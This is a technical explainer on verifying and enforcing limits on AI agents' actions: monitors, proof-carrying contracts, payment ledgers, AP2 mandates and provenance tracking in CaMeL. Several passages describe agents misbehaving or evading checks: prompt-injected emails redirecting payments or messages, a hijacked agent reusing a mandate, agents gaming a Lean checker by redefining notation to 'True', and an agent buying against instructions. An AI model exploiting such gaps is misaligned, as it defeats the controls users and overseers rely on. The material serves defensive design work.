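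Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by two standards. It is sound if everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it doesn't change the behavior of runs that already obey it. A monitor that blocks every call is sound but not transparent. Schneider showed that running several monitors at once enforces all their policies, so a user can add a new limit without rewriting the existing ones.

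### Rules with and without memory

A *stateless* rule can be checked using only the requested call, while a *stateful* rule also requires a record of what has happened so far. The user's five limits include both kinds.

| Limit | What the monitor must remember |
|---|---|
| Pay only Acme, Birch and Dahl | nothing |
| Read only /work/invoices | nothing |
| Write only /work/report | nothing |
| Pay each invoice at most once | the numbers of the invoices already paid |
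| Spend at most 200 euros | the sum committed so far |

A monitor for the three payment limits therefore needs two remembered values:

```
remember:  committed = 0,  paid = {}

when the agent requests pay(payee, amount, number):
    allow if  payee is Acme, Birch or Dahl
         and  number is not in paid
         and  amount > 0
         and  committed + amount <= 200
    if allowed, add amount to committed and number to paid
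```

Schneider describes such monitors as security automata, machines that change state with each step of the run and reject any step for which they have no transition. His rule against sending messages after reading a file needs only two states. The payment monitor needs a separate state for every combination of sum and paid invoices. It is easier to write with variables, for which Schneider provides a notation.

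The monitor has to make the decision and update its memory as a single step. Suppose the recorded total is 150 euros, two requests for 40 euros each arrive together, and the spending cap leaves room for only one of them. If the monitor checks both before it updates the total, it allows both, and spending reaches 230 euros.

Organizations often write access rules in a policy language such as Cedar. A Cedar rule permits or forbids a request based on who is asking, what action they want to take, which resource it affects, and other facts the application supplies. Cedar rules can express the limits on payees and folders directly. For the spending cap, the application has to keep the running total and supply it with each request. The total must never come from the agent, because the agent could report zero regardless of what it had spent.

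Cedar's developers proved properties of a model of the language and tested whether the real implementation agrees with that model. Ciliberto and colleagues cite this method as a way to connect proofs to running software. But the proofs and tests cannot show that the application supplies the right total.

Researchers have also built monitors specifically for agents. AgentSpec, which was compared with Soteria, is rule-based, and Agent-C enforces constraints on the order of events. FORGE, another system from 2026, evaluates rules over the history of the run and facts from outside the run. The monitor He and colleagues built into Soteria also checks each call against the trace so far.

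### The difficulty of choosing the rule

A monitor's rule specifies which calls may run, but the user cares about what happens to the money, the files or the messages, so whoever writes the rule has to work out which calls keep those safe. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this to preventing crashes in a self-driving car. A crash is easy to define, but it is much harder to list every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering leads to one.

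A monitor can enforce a rule perfectly and still allow harm if the rule is too loose, or block useful calls if it is too strict. In one travel example, a family allows 2,000 euros for a three-night trip. A rule that caps each night at 600 euros keeps the total within 1,800. But it also rejects one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, even though the total of 1,900 is within the family's limit.

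A running total solves this case, but it can be too low when some costs are hidden. Suppose the user's cap of 200 euros includes bank fees, and the bank charges up to one euro per transfer but reports the fee later. After the payments to Acme and Birch, the agent sees that it has spent 150 euros. Another payment of 48 euros would bring the visible total to 198, but fees on the three transfers could add 3 euros, for a total of 201. The largest payment certain to stay within the cap is 47 euros.

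Ciliberto and colleagues propose that software derive such a condition from a description of the tools and that the agent prove it.

### A proof for every call

In one design, a system called the Airlock sits between the agent and its tools. The agent reasons and chooses calls as usual, but must submit a proof in a formal language with each call. The contract specifies what the proof must show.

| Part of the contract | What it contains | In the example with fees |
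|---|---|---|
| State | the facts that the contract tracks | payments made and fees charged |
| Clause | what must be true of the state at every instant | payments plus fees are at most 200 euros |
| View | the part of the state that the agent can see | the payments, but not the fees |
| Tool model | every state that a call may lead to, given its input and starting state | the payment may or may not go through, with fees of at most one euro per transfer |

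From these parts the Airlock constructs the *obligation*, the statement that the agent has to prove before a particular call can run:

```
for every state s that fits the agent's view and satisfies the clause:
    the tool model admits at least one state s'       (enabledness)
    every state s' that it admits satisfies the clause
```

The agent cannot see the fees, so the proof has to cover every possible amount. It also has to cover every state the call may lead to, including intermediate ones, so spending may not exceed the cap even briefly. The obligation is true for a payment of 47 euros because 150 + 47 + 3 = 200. It is false for 48 euros, so the Airlock will not run that call.

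Without the enabledness condition, the agent could prove its obligation even when nobody has described what the bank would do with its request. Suppose the model of `pay` describes only positive amounts, and the agent requests a payment of minus 50 euros. The model admits no states for this input, so the claim that every admitted state satisfies the clause is trivially true.

The same condition lets the contract's author add preconditions. In the travel contract, the Airlock holds the travel agency's 300-euro fee. The model of the tool that releases the fee admits no states until the hotel bookings are confirmed and the consulate has granted the visa. The agency's agent therefore has to prove that the work is complete to collect the fee, and once it does, the family cannot withhold payment.

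The Airlock can reject a bad request without determining why the agent made it. In the same contract, only the consulate may receive the passport. If a malicious email persuades the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the obligation is false because the address is not the consulate's, so the Airlock rejects the call.

The checker must construct the proof obligation itself, for the same reason that a contract has to come from outside the agent. Even the notation matters, because the agent could define a shorthand that replaces the whole obligation with "True" and then submit a valid proof of that. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, agents have already exploited notation changes this way in a system that accepts Lean proofs.

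### Checking what no algorithm can decide

A policy engine has to reach every decision by itself, so unlike a proof checker, it can only apply conditions that an algorithm can evaluate. Suppose a tool runs scripts the agent has written, and the contract forbids those scripts from writing outside /work/report. No algorithm can determine, for every possible script, whether it will ever write somewhere else.

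A particular script may well have a proof, though, such as a loop argument like the one described earlier. A formal proof is a finite series of steps, and the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from the previous ones by a fixed rule. As in proof-carrying code, the agent or another program working for it has to find the steps.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the obligation is the most permissive safe condition, given the tool models and what the agent can see, so any safe rule allows only calls whose obligations are true. When no algorithm can decide whether obligations are true, every safe rule that a policy engine could apply must reject at least one call whose obligation is true. The Airlock may also refuse safe calls, because a true obligation may have no proof or the agent may not find one in time.

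### Changes while the agent looks for a proof

Finding a proof takes time, and the state may change before the call runs. Meanwhile, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control routine, which reads the current state and either waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. Each request specifies the view it relies on and the number of control steps, n, that may pass before the call. The agent must prove a *delayed obligation*, which covers every state the control model allows within n steps.

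Suppose 200 euros remain for a hotel room that costs 190. The price can rise by one euro per control step, but not after the booking starts. The delayed obligation is true for n = 10 but false for n = 11, because the price could then reach 201 euros. A larger n gives the agent more time, but the proof has to cover more possible changes. Once n steps have passed, or another tool call has run, the agent needs a new proof based on a newer view. Each accepted proof authorizes only one call.

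The control routine matters for limits that can be exceeded without any new call. In another of Ciliberto and colleagues' examples, a company lets an agent run cloud computing jobs within a budget. Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the jobs cost 6 euros a minute, and they take two minutes to shut down. The clause has to reserve 12 euros for the shutdown, so the bill may not exceed 88 euros while the jobs run normally. If the routine waits a minute between checks, it has to shut the jobs down once the bill passes 82 euros. A monitor that acts only when the agent requests something would let the bill keep growing between requests.

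### From accurate records to a safe world

The main theorem of Proof-Carrying Contracts concerns the state that the tools report. Once the contract has started, its clause holds at every instant until the contract closes, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it submits. This depends on four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only true statements.
- The tool models include every state that a call or a control step can actually reach, including changes that other people or services cause.
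- The control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clause, and preserves the clause whenever it runs.
- The Airlock follows its algorithm, so that the call it runs is the one in the proof.

By an argument similar to the one for the invoice loop, if the clause holds before a call, the accepted proof and the tool model ensure that it holds throughout the call and when the next operation begins. None of the four assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent, but the agent must be unable to bypass the Airlock.

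Ciliberto and colleagues need two further assumptions to extend the theorem from the state to the world, and these make the earlier notions of fidelity and adequacy precise. *Fidelity* means the state remains a valid description of the world throughout the run. *Adequacy* means that whenever the state describes the world and satisfies the clause, the world is safe in the sense the user or the parties intended.

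The earlier example of a 200-euro cap and two unexpected one-euro fees shows how closely fidelity and adequacy are connected. The record shows 200 euros, but 202 euros leave the account. If the record is meant to give the most that can leave the account, it is wrong, and fidelity has failed. If it is meant to give only the sum of the payments the agent ordered, it is correct, but keeping that sum within 200 euros does not give the user the protection she wanted, so adequacy has failed. The people who write a contract therefore have to decide what each record means before they can tell whether it is accurate.

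Once "safe" has a formal definition, it may be possible to prove that the checks are adequate. In a contract that counts fees, the proof may require only simple arithmetic. Such a proof does not establish that the definition captures what the user wants.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent will finish its task. A deadline is easier to guarantee, because the contract can include it as a clause and the control routine can begin closing the contract early enough to meet it.

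Ciliberto and colleagues have formalized their theory in Lean and checked the proofs there, but they leave the practical evaluation to later work, including how often agents would find the proofs they need and what resources that would take. They want that evaluation to report completed tasks and rejected calls as well as violations, so that a system cannot look successful by refusing every call.

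### Cryptographic certificates

An agent could also attach a cryptographic certificate to each action, as Gabbay (2026) proposes in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*. A compiler translates the policy from a logical formula into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false. An equation becomes the square of the difference between its two sides. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is.

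If Acme, Birch and Dahl have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the rule that a payee p must be one of them becomes:

```
(p - 1)² × (p - 2)² × (p - 3)² = 0
```

For Birch, the result is 0. For Crane, with the number 4, it is 9 × 4 × 1 = 36, so the payment breaks the rule.

The agent, or a program working for it, then produces a short certificate showing that it has data for which the whole expression is zero. Whoever receives the certificate can check it without repeating the computation and, in the zero-knowledge version, without learning the private data. In principle, a bank could confirm that a payee is on the user's approved list without seeing the list, provided the user had fixed the list in a form the agent could not change.

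A certificate shows only that the data satisfies the translated policy, under the usual cryptographic assumptions and with a small chance of error. Unlike the Airlock's obligation, it covers every outcome of the call only if the policy requires this. It also cannot reveal that the policy was badly chosen or that the compiler mistranslated it. Gabbay presents the method as a proposal, without benchmarks, and leaves open questions that include the resources needed to produce certificates.

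The word "proof" has a looser meaning in some systems. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, another 2026 proposal, attaches approval receipts, recorded assumptions and replay material to an action. Ciliberto and colleagues note that such evidence helps hold someone accountable but does not show that every possible outcome of the action respects a contract.

### What the two methods cost

For the user's five limits as they stand, a monitor is the better choice. Each check is a lookup, a comparison or an addition, so the monitor can apply the exact rule immediately. Requiring a proof would add work without allowing any more calls.

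Proofs are more attractive when the agent cannot see part of the state, when a call has uncertain effects, or when no simple rule separates safe calls from unsafe ones. They also suit agreements between parties who do not trust each other's agents, since both parties can inspect the checker and the contract in advance.

But proofs still require someone to specify the system. Instead of writing a rule, somebody has to model each tool, write a control routine, and prove that the routine preserves the clause. The models are hard to get right, particularly for services that other companies run. The guarantee fails if a model omits something the service can do, and if the model allows for too much, the agent cannot prove that useful calls are safe. Ciliberto and colleagues hope to spread this work by packaging tools and their models as reusable modules.

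The agent also has to find a proof for every call. Existing software can handle simple arithmetic automatically, but harder obligations may need a language model. These proofs may be much easier to find than the contest proofs described earlier. If each one still cost about a dollar, though, that would be expensive for a 60-euro invoice but not for a 2,000-euro trip.

Neither method ensures that the agent can still complete its task. He and colleagues object that monitors offer no verified way to continue after they block a call, and that earlier actions may already have left the agent unable to recover. The Airlock returns the reason for a rejection, but its obligation requires only that the next call preserve the clause. For example, an agent that has paid Acme and Birch cannot pay Dahl under either system, even if Dahl's invoice was the urgent one.

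The methods can also work together. Once somebody has proved that a rule is safe, proving that each call it allows is safe takes little extra work: evaluating the rule and applying the general result. The travel agent could use the 600-euro rule for ordinary bookings and look for a separate proof only to book the room for 900 euros.

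## Spending caps

"At most 200 euros in total", "at most 100 euros per payment" and "at most 200 euros a month" are three different contracts. If amount(i) and time(i) are the amount and time of the agent's i-th payment, the contracts look like this:

```
total:        the sum of all amount(i) is at most 200
per payment:  every amount(i) is at most 100
per window:   for every moment x, the sum of amount(i) over all payments
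              with  x - 30 days < time(i) <= x  is at most 200
```

"A month" can also mean a calendar month, and the checker has to remember something different for each version.

| Cap | What the checker must remember |
|---|---|
| Per payment | nothing |
| Total | the sum so far |
| Per calendar month | the sum for the current month, and which month it is |
| Over any 30 days | the amount and time of every payment in the last 30 days |

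A cap per calendar month is easy to track, but a 200-euro cap would let the agent pay 200 euros on January 31 and another 200 on February 1. A cap over any 30-day period prevents this. The checker only has to test this cap when the agent requests a payment, because the 30-day total cannot rise between payments. Both kinds of cap need a clock that the agent cannot set.

### What "spent" has to count

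All of these formulas add up amounts, but they don't specify when to add a payment to the sum. Parallel requests can together exceed the cap if the checker records each payment only when a receipt confirms it, as many people would choose to do. Suppose the agent has paid Acme 80 euros and then requests payments of 70 to Birch and 60 to Dahl in parallel. The checker has 80 on record for both requests, so it approves Birch (80 + 70 = 150) and Dahl (80 + 60 = 140). When the receipts arrive, the total is 210.

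A monitor that decides and updates its memory in a single step, as described earlier, does not solve this problem. The step works correctly, but under this rule the monitor adds nothing to its memory until the bank responds.

The guarded invoice program has a milder version of the same fault, because it adds each amount to `total` only after `pay` returns. This is harmless while payments run one at a time and always return normally. But if the connection fails after the bank has accepted an instruction, and the program catches the error and continues, `total` will be too low. Swapping two lines fixes this:

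```
    if total + inv.amount <= 200:
        total = total + inv.amount
        pay(inv.payee, inv.amount, inv.number)
```

The loop invariant is now that the committed sum is at most `total` and `total` is at most 200. It holds whether or not the payment goes through.

The requested amount may also be lower than what eventually leaves the account.

| Cost | Why the requested amount is too low | What to count at the time of the request |
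|---|---|---|
| Fee | the bank adds it afterwards | the highest fee the bank can charge |
| Currency conversion | the bank sets the rate when it processes the charge | the amount at the worst rate the bank guarantees, plus its markup |
| Tip | the restaurant enters the final amount later | the bill plus the largest tip the card will accept |
| Subscription | one approval leads to many charges | every charge that can arrive before a certain end date |
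| Late charge | a hotel bills for the minibar after checkout | the most the hotel can charge to the card |

Subscriptions can cause the largest errors. If the agent signs up for a service at 15 euros a month and the checker records only the first charge, 185 euros of a 200-euro cap still appear to be available. If the agent spends all of that, eleven more monthly charges bring the year's total to 365 euros. A subscription without an end date has no finite maximum, so no proof can show that it stays under a total cap unless something else limits what the merchant can collect.

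Users may also disagree about whether the agent's own costs count toward the cap. A paid database search costs money even if it times out without an answer. Ciliberto and colleagues handle this with a precondition that the amount already spent plus the query's maximum cost must stay within the budget.

A safe definition of "spent" is the most that the instructions given so far could ever take from the account, including what they have already taken. This amount is often higher than the bank statement suggests, because merchants may still collect the difference.

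### The payment ledger

The payment ledger in Proof-Carrying Contracts applies this definition. It relies on payment instructions that have their own spending limit, such as a single-use virtual card or a pre-authorization. To pay a merchant up to an amount q, the agent must first prove that the total reserved so far plus q is within the budget. The Airlock's payment routine then records a new identifier, the merchant and the limit q in the ledger before asking the payment provider to issue an instruction with the same details.

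For each instruction j, let r_j be the amount reserved in the ledger, u_j the limit the provider has issued, and a_j the total that the merchant has charged. Each is zero until the corresponding event happens. If B is the budget, the argument is:

```
a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j      for every instruction j
sum of r_j ≤ B

therefore   sum of a_j ≤ sum of u_j ≤ sum of r_j ≤ B
```

The first line connects the ledger to the provider's records, so it is the fidelity condition for this contract. The second is the clause that the Airlock enforces. Summing the first line over all instructions gives the result the user wanted, that charges never exceed the budget.

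It remains to prove that the first line always holds, which requires looking at each event that could change it:

- When the routine writes an entry, r_j rises from 0 to q, while u_j and a_j are still 0.
- When the provider issues the instruction, u_j rises to q, and r_j is already q.
- When the merchant charges the instruction, a_j rises, but the provider does not let it pass u_j.

Nothing lowers r_j or changes an issued limit, so the line stays true. The routine must write the ledger entry without waiting for the provider's reply, because a merchant may be able to charge an instruction before that reply reaches the Airlock. If the routine waited, no ledger entry would cover such a charge.

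In the invoice example, suppose the bank may add a fee of up to one euro to each payment. The agent therefore requests limits of 81, 71 and 61 euros.

| Event | Reserved | Issued limits | Charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The routine reserves 81 for Acme | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| The provider issues Acme's instruction | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| The routine reserves 71 for Birch | 152 | 81 | 0 |
| The agent requests 61 for Dahl, and the Airlock refuses | 152 | 81 | 0 |
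| The provider issues Birch's instruction | 152 | 152 | 0 |
| Acme charges 80, and the bank adds 1 | 152 | 152 | 81 |
| Birch charges 70, with no fee | 152 | 152 | 151 |

The Airlock refuses Dahl's payment before anyone has charged anything, because 152 + 61 = 213, which is over the cap. The receipt-based counter got this case wrong. Each of the agent's proofs is a single comparison, as long as the agent can see the reserved total.

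Ciliberto and colleagues point out that both ideas have long been used in databases. Databases reserve limited quantities before using them, and they record an action before performing it so that they can recover from a crash.

The ledger can hold back money that is never spent. If the agent reserves 150 euros for a hotel that charges only 90, the remaining 60 euros stay reserved until the contract ends. If an instruction fails without a clear answer, the whole amount stays reserved. To release the money safely, the provider would first have to cancel what is left of the instruction and confirm that no further charge can arrive. The proof above assumes fixed limits, so it would need an additional step to cover such releases.

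The same caution keeps late charges within the budget after the agent has finished, even if the Airlock is no longer running, because the reservations in the ledger at closing already cover every charge that can still arrive. This holds only if nobody can issue new instructions and the provider still enforces the old limits.

This ledger alone cannot enforce a cap per time window, because it limits how much a merchant can charge but not when. Suppose the cap is 200 euros a day. The agent issues an instruction for 200 euros on Monday and another for 200 on Tuesday, and both merchants charge on Tuesday. Each day's reservations are within the cap, yet 400 euros leave the account in one day. To prevent this, the provider would have to enforce an expiry date on each instruction, and the checker would have to count the instruction toward the cap in every window in which a merchant could still charge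 it.

### The two conditions behind the proof

The payment-ledger proof rests on two conditions, and different parties have to keep them.

The *reservation discipline* governs how instructions are created. Only the Airlock's routines may ask the provider for one, and each must write its ledger entry before asking. Nobody may remove or lower an entry or change an issued limit, and a repeated request must reuse its identifier so the provider can recognize the retry. The people who build and run the Airlock are responsible for most of this. They can verify the routines with the methods already described, since these are ordinary software under their control. They must also keep the payment credentials away from the agent, because an agent that has read the card number in the user's mail can make purchases that the ledger doesn't record.

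The *service condition* requires the provider to keep all charges under an instruction, including fees, within that instruction's limit, and to accept no charge without an instruction. The user cannot prove that the provider meets this condition, because she has no access to its software. She can ask the provider to commit to the condition and to give evidence that it complies, or she can accept the risk.

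Some ordinary banking practices break the service condition. If a card with a 60-euro limit accepts charges up to 5 percent over that limit, the merchant can collect 63 euros. Ciliberto and colleagues solve this by having the routine reserve the limit plus the tolerance. A monthly account fee is harder to handle, because the bank takes it without any instruction. The user can exclude it from the cap or set aside money for it when the contract starts. An old subscription on the same account causes the same problem, so it is best to start with a new account that has no charges or open instructions.

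If the provider breaks its promise, software could compare the bank statement with the ledger and trigger a refund from a deposit. But the refund would only compensate the user for a loss that the proof was supposed to rule out.

The argument extends to several providers. If the agent can pay by card or by bank transfer, each provider's charges must stay within its own reservations, and the combined reservations must stay within 200 euros, since two separate caps of 200 euros would allow 400 in total. The combined proof covers only accounts that the ledger includes. Whether the user's limit applies to all of her accounts depends on how her words are interpreted.

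### Costs that rise without a payment

For the earlier cloud computing jobs, with a budget of 100 euros, a price of 6 euros a minute and a two-minute shutdown, the clause is:

```
b + r·h ≤ B
```

Here b is the bill so far, r is the highest combined rate at which the running jobs can charge, and h is the time still needed to shut them down. The product r·h is the amount reserved for charges during the shutdown. The clause b ≤ 100 alone would not enforce the cap, because it would still hold when the bill reached exactly 100 with the jobs running, and no action could then keep the bill from rising further.

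If the shutdown starts when the bill is 88 euros, the reservation shrinks as fast as the bill grows:

| Minutes since shutdown began | Bill b | Time left h | Reserved r·h | b + r·h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 2 | 12 | 100 |
| 1 | 94 | 1 | 6 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The clause also limits what the agent may start. Suppose the bill is 81 euros and the agent wants to add a job that costs 4 euros a minute. Starting the job costs nothing at that moment, but it raises the combined rate to 10 euros a minute, so shutting down would cost 20 euros. That would bring the bill to 101 euros, which is over the cap, so the agent cannot prove its obligation.

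If we ignore the time the call takes, it is allowed when the bill is 78 euros, because 78 + 20 = 98. But the Airlock's control routine checks the jobs only once a minute, and another minute at the new rate would bring the required total to 108. The routine therefore has to stop the jobs as soon as the call ends. The contract remains safe, but the agent gains nothing from its new job. To get work done, an agent has to leave itself more room than the clause requires.

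Every number in the clause depends on the cloud provider. If the provider raises its prices, r is wrong, and if a job takes five minutes to stop, h is wrong. If the billing page is ten minutes out of date, b may be 60 euros too low at the original rate. In that case, calculating the bill from the running time and the highest price would be safer than reading it from the page.

### Mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

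Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) builds limits of this kind into the payment system. Google announced it in September 2025, and work on it continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user who won't be present for the purchase first signs an *open mandate*, a digital document that states her limits. She signs it on a screen that no language model controls. When the agent later finds something to buy, it signs a *closed mandate* with the exact payee and amount. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the closed mandate against the open one before it releases anything the merchant can charge.

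A user can limit spending in a payment mandate in several ways. An amount range caps each payment. A budget caps the total when the agent may use the mandate more than once. A recurrence rule sets how often the agent may use the mandate and, optionally, how many times.

None of the standard limits expresses "at most 200 euros a month, in as many payments as you like". The monthly recurrence rule allows one payment a month. A user could instead sign a separate mandate for each month, with a budget of 200 euros and execution dates within that month. AP2 also lets developers define new types of limit if they specify how to evaluate each one.

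The budget rule adds an amount to the running total when the verifier approves a closed mandate, without waiting for a receipt. If the total is 80 euros and the verifier approves 70 for Birch, the total is already 150 when Dahl's request arrives, so the verifier rejects it. This works only if there is one total. The rule doesn't specify who keeps this total, and both the credential provider and the card network may have to check the mandate. If the agent could use the same mandate with two credential providers that don't share a total, each might approve 200 euros.

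The units also need care. AP2 specifies payment amounts and the amount range in whole cents, so 200 dollars is 20000. But its example amount range has a maximum of 100.50, and its example budget is 1000.00, with no unit stated. Software that reads a budget of 20000 as dollars when the user meant cents will allow 100 times what the user intended. Every signature will still be valid, and a proof that the program stays within 20,000 dollars will still be correct, so neither will expose the error.

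AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker, because it assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection. It is less strict about parallel payments. Suppose a user signs a mandate for a single purchase of up to 200 euros, and a hijacked agent uses it to approve two purchases of 150 euros from different shops. Each passes the amount check. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the AP2 specification, forbids the agent to present another mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. But this rule relies on the agent to obey it, and the agent may be malicious. The documentation says only that credential providers, networks and payment processors "may" reject overlapping mandates, so the user's protection depends on whether one of them does.

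*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, states the requirement more strictly. An open mandate may authorize several closed ones only if its recurrence and budget limits permit reuse and the purchases together stay within every cumulative limit. Users would expect this rule, and the credential provider is well placed to enforce it because it must check the mandate before the agent can pay.

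### Single-use cards and smart-contract wallets

A single-use card corresponds to one instruction in the payment ledger, with u_j as the card's limit. If the card company enforces this limit, the user doesn't have to trust the agent or the merchant. She should first check whether the limit applies to the final charge or only to the initial authorization, because a restaurant or hotel may charge more than it first requested, and a currency conversion markup may be charged separately. Something like the ledger also has to limit how many cards the agent can create, because ten cards of 100 euros can take 1,000 euros from the account.

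A smart-contract wallet is a blockchain account whose money can move only as a program on that blockchain allows. The user can give the agent a key that works only within a spending limit and keep the key that changes the limit. The program stores the total spent so far. It checks each transfer against the limit, adds the amount to the total and moves the money in one transaction, which either succeeds completely or has no effect. A direct transfer is therefore reserved and charged at the same moment, so parallel requests cannot both use the same remaining budget.

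However, delayed charges can return through allowances, which on many blockchains let another program withdraw tokens from an account later. A wallet that counts only its own transfers will miss these withdrawals, so it has to count the whole allowance against the cap when the agent grants it. The transaction fee may also come from a different balance. A cap of 200 tokens limits the loss in euros only while the token's price stays the same. The wallet also doesn't control the user's bank card. Ciliberto and colleagues observe that a smart contract binds what happens on the blockchain, while an agent's other payments take place elsewhere.

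### How much of this has been verified

Researchers have begun to analyze agent payment protocols formally. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) covers the specifications of AP2, x402, MPP and ACP. It verifies security relations for each protocol separately and then combines them into a shared set of properties. Earlier work applied formal methods to individual standards, including the EMV chip card standard.

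Analyzing a specification can show that its rules permit an attack even when everyone follows them, but not that a particular bank follows them, that its software adds up a budget correctly, or that two companies count spending toward the same total. *Beyond the Mandate* likewise assumes that implementations follow AP2's cryptographic rules, so attackers cannot forge a signature or substitute a mandate.

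The payment-ledger proof shows that accurate limits keep total spending within the cap, assuming the provider honours each limit. Smart-contract wallets are the most promising place to verify that assumption, because the program that enforces the limit is often short and public, and static verification can cover every sequence of transfers. A bank's internal systems are usually neither short nor public, so for cards and mandates the assumption still rests on the provider's promise, supported by tests, audits and liability.

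### When an old permission outlives the instruction

A limit can also fail because it never reaches the company that handles the money. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. Weeks earlier, she had authorized the agent's software to use her account with the shop, so the shop receives a valid access token and completes the order. Only the agent's provider has a record of her instruction not to buy.

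"Do not buy" is a spending cap of zero for one task. The payment ledger would enforce it by rejecting any positive reservation. But the token belongs to the account and contains nothing about the task. Even a token with its own cap of 200 dollars would have let the purchase through.

Luitel proposes that the agent's provider turn the instruction into a structured limit, which the user approves and the provider signs. Each request would include a reference to this signed record, and the shop would check the purchase against it at checkout. The task's limit would then apply even if the account permits more.

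The AI AGENT Act, introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the user's instruction to the shop's and payment service's records.

AP2 closes part of the gap, because a mandate can list the permitted items, shops and amounts, and the specification recommends that it expire as soon as the task allows. But a mandate can remain valid after its purpose has passed. If the user signed one last week for the same shirt at up to 50 dollars, and it is unused and still valid, today's purchase may satisfy all its limits. The agent chooses which mandate to present, and how it chooses is outside AP2's scope. A user who changes her mind therefore needs a way to revoke the old mandate, and the credential provider has to learn of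 the revocation before the agent pays.

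## Recipient restrictions

Suppose the user adds "Email the report to my accountant and nobody else" to her instruction. She may mean that the agent can send mail only to the accountant's address. She may also mean that the agent must get this address from her and not from something it reads while working, or that nobody except the accountant may end up with the report's contents. People rarely separate these limits because an ordinary attack, such as an email asking for a copy of the report, breaks all three.

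For a call c that sends a message, let to(c) be the address it names, body(c) the contents, and recipients(c) everyone who receives them. For a value v, let sources(v) be everything from which the program derived v, and readers(v) everyone who may see it. If A is a list of approved addresses, the limits are:

```
allowlist:         to(c) ∈ A
provenance:        sources(to(c)) ⊆ {user}
information flow:  recipients(c) ⊆ readers(body(c))
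```

Suppose A contains the accountant and Birch, because the agent sometimes has to ask Birch about an invoice. Each rule then blocks messages that another allows:

| What the agent does | Allowlist | Provenance | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the report to an attacker's address that it found in an email | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Sends the report to the accountant, with the correct address copied from her email signature | allows | blocks | allows |
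| Sends the report to Birch, whose address the user typed in | allows | allows | blocks |
| Sends the office opening hours to a new address that the user typed in | blocks | allows | allows |

### Which address a call may name

An allowlist is a stateless precondition on a single call. Ciliberto and colleagues derive this precondition from a record, Sent, of which document has gone to which recipient. If the agent sends document d to recipient r, and Sent' is the record at any moment during the call, the tool model and the clause are:

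```
Sent ⊆ Sent' ⊆ Sent ∪ {(d, r)}     (what the call may do)
Sent ⊆ Allowed                      (what must stay true)
```

The call may add the pair (d, r) to the record, so the clause is certain to still hold afterward only if that pair is in Allowed. Because Allowed lists pairs, the user can approve Birch for questions about its own invoice without approving it for the report. A pair enters the record as soon as any part of the document may have reached the recipient, and it stays there even if delivery fails.

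This model assumes that the call discloses the document only to r, but email often reaches more people. A message can also have recipients in its CC and BCC fields, so the precondition has to cover every recipient field. Calendar invitations and shared documents also disclose information, usually through tools that people don't think of as sending mail.

A mailing list is one address with many readers. The tool model for a list has to add a pair for every member, and every pair must be in Allowed. If the checker does not have access to the membership, the proof has to cover every membership the list could have, which is rarely possible. The user can then either keep mailing lists off A or accept anyone the list's owner admits.

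The accountant's mailbox may automatically forward a copy of everything to an assistant. This happens after the agent's call has ended, so no check on the agent's side can prevent it. In a contract with the agent, "nobody else" can therefore mean at most that the agent itself sends the report to nobody else.

An exact comparison distinguishes look-alike addresses, since a computer treats the letter l and the digit 1 as different characters. Look-alikes cause harm when a rule compares display names, which senders choose freely, or when the user adds the wrong address to A because it looks right. A pattern meant to approve a whole company can also admit outsiders. The pattern `*@firm.example` covers the company's ordinary addresses, but `*firm.example` also covers `eve@notfirm.example`, and anyone could register that domain.

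Payments have the same problem in a more expensive form. "Pay only Acme, Birch and Dahl" restricts a name, but the money goes to an account. A forged invoice can carry Birch's name and the attacker's account number. If `pay` takes the account from the invoice, the payment can satisfy every limit in the user's instruction. The contract should instead require:

```
payee(c) ∈ {Acme, Birch, Dahl}  and  account(c) = registered(payee(c))
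```

`registered` is a table of accounts that the user has confirmed and the agent cannot edit. If Birch really does change banks, this protection will delay its next payment, because the checker rejects payments to the new account until someone confirms it.

### Where the address may come from

A fixed list of recipients does not suit a request such as "tell Bob the meeting is at three", because the user may never have approved Bob's address. The user expects the agent to find the address in a reliable source, and a provenance rule can express this if the checker has a record of where each value came from.

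CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known system that keeps such records for agents. It builds on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which one language model plans and another reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model receives the user's request, but none of the data the tools return, and writes a program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. To extract information from an email or a web page, the program calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.

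As in Meijer's workflows, an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step to the program, but it can still change a value that the program uses. Nikolaou and colleagues give a short example, slightly simplified here:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant("Extract Bob's email from: " + messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An attacker who can post in the channel could write that Bob has a new address. The quarantined model would return the attacker's address, and the program would send the message there without departing from its plan.

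CaMeL therefore attaches two tags to every value, one for its sources and one for its permitted readers. Its developers call these tags capabilities, although the word usually means an unforgeable right to use a resource. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their tags. A policy for this program could require the recipient to come from a trusted source. It would deny the call on the last line, because `email` derives from channel messages that anyone may have written.

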